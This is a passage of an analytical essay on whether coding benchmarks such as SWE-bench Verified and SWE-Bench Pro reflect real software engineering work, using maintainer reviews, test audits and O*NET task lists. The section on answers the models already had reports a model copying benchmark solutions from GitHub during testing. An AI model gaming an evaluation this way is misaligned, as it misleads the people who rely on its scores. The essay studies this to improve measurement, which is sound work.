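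Later research supports some of Lehman's laws better than others. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of research. Every study of open-source software in its comparison supported continuing change and continuing growth. Many contradicted increasing complexity, and the review concluded that later changes did not seem to become more difficult. These findings are especially relevant because the public SWE-bench tasks also come from open-source projects. But Lehman's law of increasing complexity makes an exception for projects in which people work to control complexity. A project may remain easy to change because its maintainers do a lot of this work, which most of the studies didn't measure because they looked only at the size of the code or its growth.

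The benchmarks leave out what happens after a change, because a task ends once the tests have run. If a website had accepted a username ending in a newline before Django's fix, somebody would have to decide whether to rename the account, and perhaps explain the decision to its owner. Other programmers would have to understand the new pattern and keep it working through later versions of Python.

### Whether the other work would shrink

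A serious reply to these arguments is that they all describe software development as people organise it. Much coordination and documentation exists because a company has to divide the work among people who can each keep track of only part of it. If agents did more of the work, some of that coordination and documentation might become unnecessary rather than need automating.

Brooks's account supports this reply, since the communication paths appear only when managers divide the work. If three engineers with agents could build what ten engineers build now, the number of paths between people would fall from 45 to three. Coordination would then take a smaller share of the time in the formula for the share of a job that AI can do, even if agents could do none of it. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising the main results of a piece of research, which AI systems might not need if they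 have other ways of communicating with each other. A list of tasks based on how people work now could therefore be a poor guide to what remains for them to do.

The reply works less well for communication with people outside the team. Software has to fit the rules of institutions and connect with other organisations' systems. Brooks thought much of its complexity came from this, and that redesigning the software alone could not remove it. Even an engineer who builds a payroll system alone, with agents writing all the code, has to find out how the company pays overtime. Agents could also create new coordination work. When several agents change the same program, something has to divide the task, reconcile their changes and detect incompatible assumptions.

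Agents might also learn to find out what people want. Gu and colleagues propose training models to collaborate with people as one direction for research. The reply can again draw on Brooks, who recommended rapid prototyping, in which developers quickly build a rough version, let the client try it and revise the requirements. If agents can build each version more quickly, clients can try more of them. Progress on Brooks's accidental difficulties would then help with an essential one, so the two are less separate than his argument suggests.

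Hamblin and colleagues have shown that researchers can test at least part of this ability. They gave agents the original versions of 58 design proposals and compared the agents' criticisms and suggested revisions with those of expert reviewers. The best agent scored 0.447 out of 1. But criticising a written proposal is different from questioning a client who has not yet thought about the problem. Some requirements are also choices somebody has to make. An agent could explain what would happen if applications controlled their own waiting times in Kubernetes, but the people who run the shared computers may still want to decide whether to allow this. That decision might take only a few minutes, so the need for human decisions does not by itself mean a lot of engineering work will remain.

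A similar reply to Naur starts from his advice that a new team taking over a dead program should discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the program. If agents make rewriting much cheaper, companies could follow that advice more often, and losing the original programmers would matter less. But the new version would still have to do everything users rely on, including things nobody wrote down.

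### What each side would have to show

Reiter (2025), in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, accepts that a model with a high SWE-bench score may also be good at other engineering tasks and may write secure, maintainable code, but he objects to assuming this without evidence. That objection is fair, but it applies to both sides, because the fact that a benchmark doesn't test an activity is not evidence that agents do it badly.

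People who think that most of the job lies outside the benchmarks need to show that the omitted work takes a large share of engineers' time and that agents do it much worse than they write patches. To draw conclusions about the future, they also need evidence that this work remains when agents write most of the code, which time records from teams where people write the code cannot provide.

Those who expect agents to reduce the work outside the benchmarks need to compare similar teams with and without agents, and measure how much coordination each finished feature requires. Fewer meetings would not be enough evidence, because a team might have stopped holding useful ones. Researchers would also have to check whether misunderstandings and faults became more common in the following months.

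A suitable test of requirements work would begin with a vague request from a real client. The agent would have to decide which questions to ask and when to show the client a prototype. The test would measure success by whether the client used the finished product, since tests written in advance would reveal the requirements the agent was supposed to discover.

Testing Naur's and Lehman's arguments would require a longer experiment. Agents would maintain one program through a year or more of new demands, without help from its original programmers, while people maintained a similar program that they knew well. Researchers could then request the same kind of change to both programs and compare the effort required. If the agents' program were just as easy to change, it would be much harder to argue that software depends on knowledge that only its programmers can hold.

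## Whether passing the tests means the work is acceptable

Automated tests can pass a patch that a maintainer would send back, or fail a patch that solves the problem. Researchers have looked for the first kind of error by showing passing patches to maintainers and by writing stricter tests. They have looked for the second mainly by examining tasks that strong models keep failing.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

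For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR had four active maintainers review a total of 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Five models wrote the patches, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

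A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, though they may have remembered some of the merged changes or recognised an AI model's style. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient towards the agents than a real one.

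The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections probably reflect small matters of taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. The 68% is also uncertain, because it is based on only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. If the true figure were 55%, the model in the example would have an adjusted rate of 62%, and if it were 81%, the rate would be 42%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

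The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below it before. The two gaps imply that just under 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or between 33% and 34% after the adjustment. So about four in ten passing patches were not good enough on the adjusted figures, and about six in ten on the raw figures. METR summarizes this as roughly half.

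The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so a strict reviewer could account for some of the difference.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch that had passed: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often, but the maintainers accepted only a few more of its patches, because many of those that now passed had poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. A patch with poor code may still work for users, but it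 makes more work for whoever has to change that code later.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise, as Schave did with the username fix. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The study therefore measures first drafts, which is still the right test of autonomous completion, because a patch that a maintainer has to send back needs human help. But some patches might have needed only one short comment, and METR did not test how much help they needed.

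Counting only the patches that maintainers would accept can greatly reduce the estimated share of a job that AI could do unaided. In the earlier illustration, writing changes took 30% of an engineer's time and agents completed 80% of it, which contributed 24 percentage points to the total. If that 80% were a pass rate and maintainers would accept only 58% of the passing patches, as METR's adjusted figures suggest, the contribution would fall to about 14 points. Time horizons shrink even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about eight minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers, although METR warns that SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates.

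### Whether newer models have closed the gap

METR also found that pass rates were rising faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This evidence is weak, since the standard error is 5.5 points and the true difference could easily be zero. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

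A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, made a much bolder claim from the same data, that AI models had not become better at programming for over a year. It tested whether a rising line or a flat one better predicted acceptance rates. For each model in turn, it fitted both lines to the other models and predicted the acceptance rate of the one left out. The flat line had the smaller average squared error, 0.0100 against 0.0129.

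Five data points are too few to support that claim. One unusual model can tilt a line fitted to them enough to make its predictions unreliable, even if the models are improving. GPT-5, whose code quality was poor, came near the end of the period and would have pulled the line down. The post is right, however, that nobody had measured later models as carefully. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller research updates, had no follow-up by mid-November 2026, when the newest model in the study was more than a year old.

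The nearest substitute comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change. Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

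One task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly. This doesn't affect the output now, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The task's author made this a blocker, and a test that checked only the output would have missed it.

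On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter requirements, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores are far below the 97% that the best agent had reached on SWE-bench Verified, but they are not merge rates. Cognition chose difficult tasks, keeps them private, and sells a competing product. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, so its standard may be higher than the one human contributors face. The results are good evidence that newer models still write patches that maintainers would object to, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens on ordinary tasks.

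Two other recent papers also suggest that passing the tests does not mean the work is acceptable. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned maintainers' review comments into tests and reports that many working repairs still failed those tests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that merge rates in live projects did not rise significantly after upgrades to models with higher SWE-Bench Pro scores.

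### Faulty patches that pass

Some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected did not work properly, so the tests had missed a bug. OpenAI calls tests that check too little of the requested change low-coverage tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores results so that the program can reuse them. The hidden tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or retrieves anything would pass.

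*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often incorrect patches pass SWE-bench Verified by having AI models write stricter tests. A model first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote faulty patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, about one in five failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

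In one Django task, the agent's code has to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would crash on a website whose settings gave the password as a number.

Stricter tests also give wrong results. Yu and colleagues checked their tests by hand, found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the original patch, and corrected them. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) then checked 90 Django patches. Eight of the 60 that the stricter tests had rejected were correct, and three of the 30 they had accepted were wrong. Most of the rejections were right, so weak tests inflate scores substantially.

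The average agent's score fell by 14.6 percentage points under the stricter tests. In METR's study, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the pass rate on the original tests. The two studies covered different models and tasks, but we would expect a larger gap with maintainers because they object to poor code as well as to bugs. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the average drop was 16.5 points, no better than on the older benchmark, which suggests that harder tasks do not come with better tests.

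### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was an overly strict test, which requires details of the solution that the description never mentions. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The original contributor had created a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests imported it by name. Any solution without a function of that name failed, even if it worked correctly.

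Another 18.8% had underspecified prompts, meaning the tests required behaviour that the description left out and that an agent could not reasonably infer. One pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in the same function. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.

A misleading prompt points the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Dan and colleagues found one in a task from the webclients project. The task's instructions said a function would receive one element of a web page, but the test gave it the whole page.

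The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model found them hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. The other 362 tasks probably contain few faults of this kind, since o3 solved them reliably. They could easily have low-coverage tests, though, because such tests make a task easier to pass, and an audit of failures is likely to miss them.

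METR's result can be consistent with OpenAI's because they asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution. METR had maintainers review particular failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. This method misses an unfair task if the agent's patch was wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

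After the audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. By July 2026 it had audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two separate groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the second, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Based on these results, OpenAI estimated that 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

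The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Some disagreement is to be expected, because deciding whether a test checks enough means imagining wrong solutions that nobody has submitted.

Scale AI published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro in October, in which Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They accepted a correction to a task's instructions only after a second engineer, who had never seen the original, solved the task from the new text alone. One task, from the security scanner Vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. The original instructions were to keep names exactly as the computer returned them, but the test required "Sample" where agents reported "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task. After the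 instructions were changed to include removing the ending, all five systems the researchers tried solved it.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, which shows that many of the earlier failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. The repairs also left less for an agent to decide, as did OpenAI's removal of vague issues from SWE-bench Verified.

### Answers the models already had

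OpenAI's engineers considered the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified extremely difficult or impossible to solve. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. But the best score had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval*. An agent with that score failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Either the faults were less serious than the engineers thought, or the agent had information that was not in the task descriptions.

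One way an agent could know a benchmark's problems or their solutions is through contamination, meaning that they were in the model's training data. All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, whose code and release notes are the kind of text that AI companies train on.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it.

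OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns for each, to find out what they had memorized. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, another model checked the most striking cases to make sure it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix for at least one task.

Gemini 3 Flash did so for the username bug, writing out the two-line patch with the correct line numbers from little more than the task's identification number. Grosse's report had proposed changing both the start and the end of the pattern. The model changed only the end, as the merged patch does, so it was not just repeating the report. It may have learned the fix from Django's current code rather than from the benchmark, but in either case the fix was in its training data.

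These are the clearest cases that OpenAI found. OpenAI does not say how many tasks the models could recall, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed might also have been able to work it out. The evidence shows that models from three companies are contaminated, but not how many points this adds to their scores. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch. Dan and colleagues cannot rule out memorisation in their repaired version, because the public fixes are older than the models.

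An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI found that a leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The model could evidently do about two-thirds of these tasks without copying, but the other 114 successes were not evidence of its ability to write code. The repaired version cuts agents off from the internet. Cognition allows some internet use but gives a zero to any run that unfairly consulted a solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

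### Why the errors need not cancel out

Since some faults raise scores and others lower them, one might hope that the pass rate comes out about right. Let *q* be the share of tasks on which an agent writes an acceptable patch. Let *f* be the share of acceptable patches that fail the tests, and *w* the share of unacceptable patches that pass. The pass rate is then

p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)w

The errors cancel only if the share of tasks with acceptable patches that fail, *qf*, equals the share with unacceptable patches that pass, (1 − *q*)*w*. Suppose the tests fail 20% of acceptable patches (*f*) and pass 20% of unacceptable ones (*w*). An agent that writes acceptable patches for 50% of the tasks then gets a pass rate of 50%, which is correct. But an agent that does so for 20% of the tasks gets 32%, and one that does so for 90% gets 74%. The pass rate overstates the weaker agent's performance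 and understates the stronger one's, so an improvement of 70 percentage points appears as 42.

In practice *f* and *w* are unlikely to be equal, and *w* depends on what counts as acceptable. If we take the maintainers' judgment as the standard and assume that the tests never reject a good patch, METR's adjusted figures imply that about 36% of the unacceptable patches passed. The figure would be lower under a standard that ignored code quality.

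Counting faulty tasks does not settle the direction of the overall error either. Dan and colleagues sorted the 480 tasks that they changed or removed by the main fault in each:

| Main fault | Tasks | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 247 | Lowers them |
| Tests require something that the instructions omit | 141 | Lowers them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
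| Tests check too little | 34 | Raises them |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Raises them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores are about seven times as common as faults that raise them. But for 223 of the 247 tasks in the table's first row, the researchers changed only the grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests, and many of those changes may not have changed any result. The table also omits copying from GitHub because it is not a fault in any one task, but copying accounted for 114 of one model's successes.

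Contamination is a separate problem, because a patch that a model reproduces from its training data may be entirely acceptable. The pass is misleading only as a prediction of how the agent would do on new bugs, whose fixes could not have been in that data.

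## How benchmark tasks compare with official task lists for the occupation

Even a benchmark with perfect tests would measure only the kinds of work it contains. To judge how much of the job that is, we need a description of the job written independently of any benchmark. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, lists 17 tasks for software developers. Correcting errors in existing software, which makes up most of SWE-bench Verified, is part of one of them.

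### What SWE-bench Verified contains

Brand and Denain, drawing on an analysis by Amazon, say that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features and 4% are refactoring. Of the 500 tasks, that is about 435 bug fixes, 45 features and 20 refactorings. Even the refactoring tasks must each have changed something that a test could detect, such as the name of a function, so they are not pure reorganisation of code.

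The fixes are also small. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an engineer who already knew the code would finish about nine in ten of them in under an hour. The original patches change an average of five lines for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks estimated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for tasks estimated at one to four hours. That averages about 13 lines across the benchmark, compared with 107 in SWE-Bench Pro. Amazon found that the average task requires changes to fewer than two functions, the named blocks of code that each do one job.

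Some fixes probably take longer than estimated. METR had engineers complete six of the tasks, four of which were estimated at under 15 minutes. Those four took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 494, and METR's engineers may not have known the code as well as the engineers the estimates were meant for.

Five of the 12 projects, including Django, supply more than 80% of the tasks. All five are tools that programmers use, such as libraries for mathematics and drawing charts. Brand and Denain point out that most engineers work on private code that is not in any model's training data.

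Half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest were about 12 years old when Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025. One task concerns Django projects moving from Python 2 to Python 3, a change now long past. Working on old code is a normal part of engineering, since large companies often keep software running for years after official support ends. But Python programmers generally adopt new versions quickly, and the older tasks seldom involve practices that became common later, such as type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects.

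Brand and Denain concluded that very high scores would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. The best score has since reached 97%, which meets that standard, though contamination and weak tests may have inflated it. SWE-Bench Pro extends the evidence to larger changes, including new features.

### How O\*NET builds its lists

O\*NET describes about 1,000 occupations. For each one, it publishes short statements of the tasks involved and collects ratings of those tasks from people who do the job and from experts on the occupation. It updates occupations in batches. The August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* page.

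Respondents rate every task for relevance, importance and frequency, according to O\*NET's *Task Ratings*. They give importance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the website converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100, as O\*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* explains. The conversion is

importance score = (average rating − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) × 100

An average rating of 3 therefore becomes 50, and an average of 4 becomes 75. The ratings come from samples and have a margin of error, both of which the database reports, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

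O\*NET's *Task Statements* divides tasks into core and supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of respondents considered it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3. All other tasks are supplemental.

A supplemental task can still be very important to the people who do it. The highest-rated task for software developers, with a score of 78, is monitoring equipment to make sure that a system runs as specified. It is supplemental even though its importance is far above the threshold, so its relevance must have been too low. Probably, many developers never look after a running system, while those who do consider it one of the most important parts of their job.

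None of the three ratings measures hours. A developer might set performance standards once a year and still rate the task highly, because a bad standard would spoil months of work. The formula for the share of a job that AI could do uses time shares, which have to come from time-use studies.

### The software developer's tasks, one by one

The table below lists the tasks in O\*NET's *Software Developers* entry, with shortened wording. The judgments about benchmark coverage are ours.

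An official task counts as covered if solving a benchmark task requires doing the main work in the official description and the tests check the result. It counts as partly covered if the agent does only some of that work, or if the work doesn't affect the score.

| Task | Importance | Type | Covered by pull-request benchmarks? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a design that meets users' needs is feasible within limits of time and cost | 77 | Core | No | Somebody has already decided that the change is worth making |
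| Develop or direct testing, programming or documentation | 73 | Core | Partly | Agents write code and often tests, but only the code affects the score |
| Confer with analysts, engineers and programmers to design systems | 69 | Core | No | The agent has no colleagues |
| Modify existing software to correct errors, suit new hardware or improve performance | 69 | Core | Yes | Most of the tasks are bug fixes |
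| Write reports and correspondence about a project's specifications or progress | 67 | Core | No | The only product that counts is a patch |
| Recommend and plan a new system or changes to an existing one | 65 | Core | Partly | The agent plans its own change but does not advise on whether to make it |
| Store, retrieve and process data to analyse what a system can do and needs to do | 65 | Core | No | The agent receives no data from a system in use |
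| Design, develop and modify systems, using models to predict the effects of a design | 64 | Core | Partly | The agent develops and modifies code, but mostly within an existing design |
| Set performance standards for a system | 63 | Core | No | The hidden tests set the standard |
| Consult customers or other departments about proposals, progress or technical issues | 59 | Core | No | The agent has nobody to consult |
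| Ask managers about the limits and capabilities of data-processing projects | 58 | Core | No | The agent has no manager |
| Monitor equipment to make sure that a system runs as specified | 78 | Supplemental | No | The task ends before anybody uses the software |
| Coordinate the installation of software | 69 | Supplemental | No | The evaluation software applies the patch |
| Supervise programmers and other technical staff | 63 | Supplemental | No | The agent has no staff |
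| Supervise and assign work to programmers, designers and others | 53 | Supplemental | No | The agent has no staff |
| Choose a hardware configuration to suit costs, security needs and other requirements | 52 | Supplemental | No | The test environment comes ready-made |
| Train users | 48 | Supplemental | No | The software has no users during the test |

The benchmarks cover one of the 11 core tasks, partly cover three, and leave out the other seven and all six supplemental tasks. Weighting the core tasks by importance makes almost no difference, because their importance scores all lie between 58 and 77. The covered task accounts for 9% of the core tasks' total importance, and the three partly covered tasks account for 28%.

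Some of these judgments are debatable. The benchmarks arguably cover the modification of existing software only in part, since bug fixes far outnumber every other kind of change. The data task could count as partly covered, because agents run programs and study the output to find a fault, but six of the 11 core tasks would still fall outside the benchmarks.

Pull-request benchmarks cover few of the kinds of task on the official list, but they may still cover a large part of a developer's working time, because some tasks take much more time than others. A developer might spend four days a week changing existing software and an hour a month on performance standards, yet the list gives each task one row.

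Some statements on the list also overlap. Two core statements describe conferring with people inside the organisation about what a project needs, and two supplemental ones describe supervising technical staff, so counting statements gives too much weight to coordination. No statement covers code review. The closest one is about supervising programmers, but reviewers are usually colleagues rather than supervisors. Phrases such as "data processing" managers suggest that parts of the list describe an older style of computing.

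O\*NET's other ratings for the same occupation give some support to the view that coding is central. Programming has the highest score of any transferable skill, 75, ahead of judgment and decision making at 66. Of the 41 general work activities that O\*NET rates for every occupation, working with computers scores highest for software developers, at 90. But communicating with supervisors, colleagues and subordinates scores 81, and 71% of respondents called working in a team extremely important. Developers evidently need to be good at both programming and working with others, and a job can depend heavily on programming skill even when nobody is writing code. For example, a developer judging whether a design is feasible has to know how hard it would be to program.

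For the same reason, a "No" in the table does not mean that agents would do the task badly.

### The occupation that the benchmarks resemble most

O\*NET has a separate entry, *Computer Programmers*, for people whose role is much closer to a benchmark agent's. According to the entry, they create, modify and test code, working from specifications that software developers or others have drawn up. O\*NET's division between developers and programmers roughly matches Brooks's distinction between deciding what to say and saying it.

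The programmers' list also has 17 tasks, and the four with the highest scores all involve writing or changing code:

- writing, analysing, reviewing and rewriting programs (86)
- correcting errors and rechecking the program (85)
- revising, repairing or expanding existing programs (84)
- writing, updating and maintaining programs for specific jobs, such as tracking inventory (79)

By the table's standard, the benchmarks clearly cover correcting errors and revising existing programs, and they cover much of the other two tasks. For example, the agent that repaired Django's username bug did almost exactly what the statement about errors describes. Conducting trial runs of programs, another core task, scores 74. Agents do this constantly, but the benchmarks do not grade it.

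A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore much better evidence about the work of computer programmers, as O\*NET defines the occupation, than about the work of software developers. But programmers also have core tasks other than writing code, such as consulting managers and engineers to clarify what a program is for (76), documenting programs so that others can understand them (64) and helping computer operators solve problems (63). Two-thirds of the programmers who responded reported constant contact with other people, compared with 35% of the software developers.

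The programmers' occupation is also small. According to O\*NET, US employment in 2024 was 121,200 for programmers and 1,693,800 for software developers, about 14 times as many.

The share of people across the two occupations who mainly write code may be higher than the one in 15 these figures suggest. O\*NET lists "Java Developer" as a typical job title for a programmer and "Application Developer" as one for a software developer, but people with those titles might do the same work at different companies. A junior software developer may also receive detailed specifications, just as a programmer does. The two lists are therefore more useful as descriptions of two roles than as a count of how many people fill each one.

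### Coverage of the whole economy

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made a much larger comparison with O\*NET, examining 43 AI agent benchmarks that contain 72,342 tasks in total. Their paper, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, reports 13.0% coverage for SWE-bench, which is easy to misread as the share of a software engineer's job that the benchmark tests.

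The researchers classified tasks by domain and by skill. The domains are the 23 broad job families into which O\*NET sorts all occupations, such as legal work, management, or computing and mathematics. The skills are the same 41 general work activities that O\*NET rates for software developers. They range from getting information to operating vehicles and fall into four groups: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others.

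GPT-5 then read the instructions for each task and chose all the domains and skills that applied. To save money, the researchers used a sample from each large benchmark, such as 300 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. When people checked some of the model's choices, they agreed with about nine in ten. A benchmark's coverage is the percentage of domains, or of skills, that the model chose for at least one of the benchmark's tasks.

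The next table compares SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro with SWT-Bench, which tests whether agents can write tests for real bugs, and GDPval, an OpenAI collection of 220 tasks from many occupations. Wang and colleagues published the percentages, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench | 4.3% (1 of 23) | 19.5% (8 of 41) |
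| SWE-bench | 13.0% (3 of 23) | 17.1% (7 of 41) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 29.3% (12 of 41) |
| GDPval | 47.8% (11 of 23) | 58.5% (24 of 41) |
| All 43 together | 56.5% (13 of 23) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

These percentages are measured against the work of the entire US economy, including farming, nursing and construction. Software developers all belong to one job family, which is one of the 23 domains, so a benchmark that tested every part of their job and nothing else would cover 4.3% of domains, the same as SWT-Bench. A low domain percentage is therefore not a flaw in a software benchmark, and GDPval's higher percentage does not make it a better test of software engineers.

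The skill figures have a similar problem, because many of the 41 activities hardly matter to a developer. O\*NET rates the importance of operating vehicles at 3 out of 100 for the occupation, and repairing mechanical equipment at 2. Only 18 activities score at least 50. SWE-bench covers seven of the 41 activities and SWE-Bench Pro covers 12, so they cover at most 39% and 67% of these 18 important activities, and less if any of the activities they cover score below 50.

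Even those limits are generous, because an activity counts as covered if a single task involves it. A benchmark with one task that involved scheduling and 299 that did not would get full credit for scheduling. The model also classified tasks from their instructions, regardless of what the tests check. For example, doing a task properly might require an agent to interpret information for other people, even if the score depended only on the code.

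The finding that matters most for software jobs concerns interaction with others. Across all 43 benchmarks, tasks are heavily concentrated in two activities, getting information and working with computers, and very few involve dealing with people. Four of the 18 activities that are important to software developers belong to that neglected group:

- communicating with supervisors, colleagues and subordinates (81)
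- interpreting information for others (65)
- building and keeping working relationships (64)
- giving consultation and advice (57)

The table of developers' tasks shows the same gap as the benchmarks, with nearly all the conferring, consulting and supervising missing. Wang and colleagues used different parts of O\*NET and a language model's judgments, so the agreement is some reassurance that the table does not simply reflect one person's reading of the list.

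Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers have chosen tasks largely for convenience, favouring work with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. They were mainly concerned with whole fields that benchmarks neglect. Computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of US employment but dominate the benchmarks. Management gets 1.4% of the benchmark examples, even though 88% of its work is digital. The same preference can explain which software engineering tasks the benchmarks include. A bug with a clear report and a test is easier to turn into a benchmark task than a disagreement between two departments about what a program should do.

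The researchers also divided records of agents' attempts at the tasks into steps and compared success rates on tasks with different numbers of steps. In software engineering, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Agents were better at self-contained reasoning and production than at finding information or coordinating with others. But the benchmarks had tested different agents, so some of the differences between activities may come from which agents attempted which tasks.

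### Whether O\*NET is too coarse

All of these comparisons depend on O\*NET's task descriptions, which are very broad. In June 2026 Epoch AI objected that they are too vague for tracking the automation of AI research. The closest occupation in O\*NET is computer and information research scientists, which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI doesn't blame O\*NET for this, since its creators had to describe the whole US economy and began before large language models existed. But economists use the same descriptions to estimate jobs' exposure to AI, so any vagueness affects those estimates too.

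The statements for software developers have the same weakness. One of them covers developing or directing testing procedures, programming and documentation. That makes six kinds of work, from writing a function to managing a team of testers. An agent might be able to write the function without help but not manage the testers, so a single verdict on the statement hides most of what we want to know. A verdict of "partly covered" is often a sign that a statement contains several tasks.

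As a remedy, Epoch AI proposes a more detailed task list for one field, AI research. Its researchers reviewed earlier work and brainstormed to produce more than 60 tasks, grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers watching training runs to catch and fix problems, keeping large computer clusters working and well used, and keeping the systems that serve AI models to the public stable and able to recover from failures. O\*NET's list for software developers has one statement about monitoring for all such work.

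The researchers split a task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. They also went into more detail where the work requires taste, such as deciding whether to try a training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do such work.

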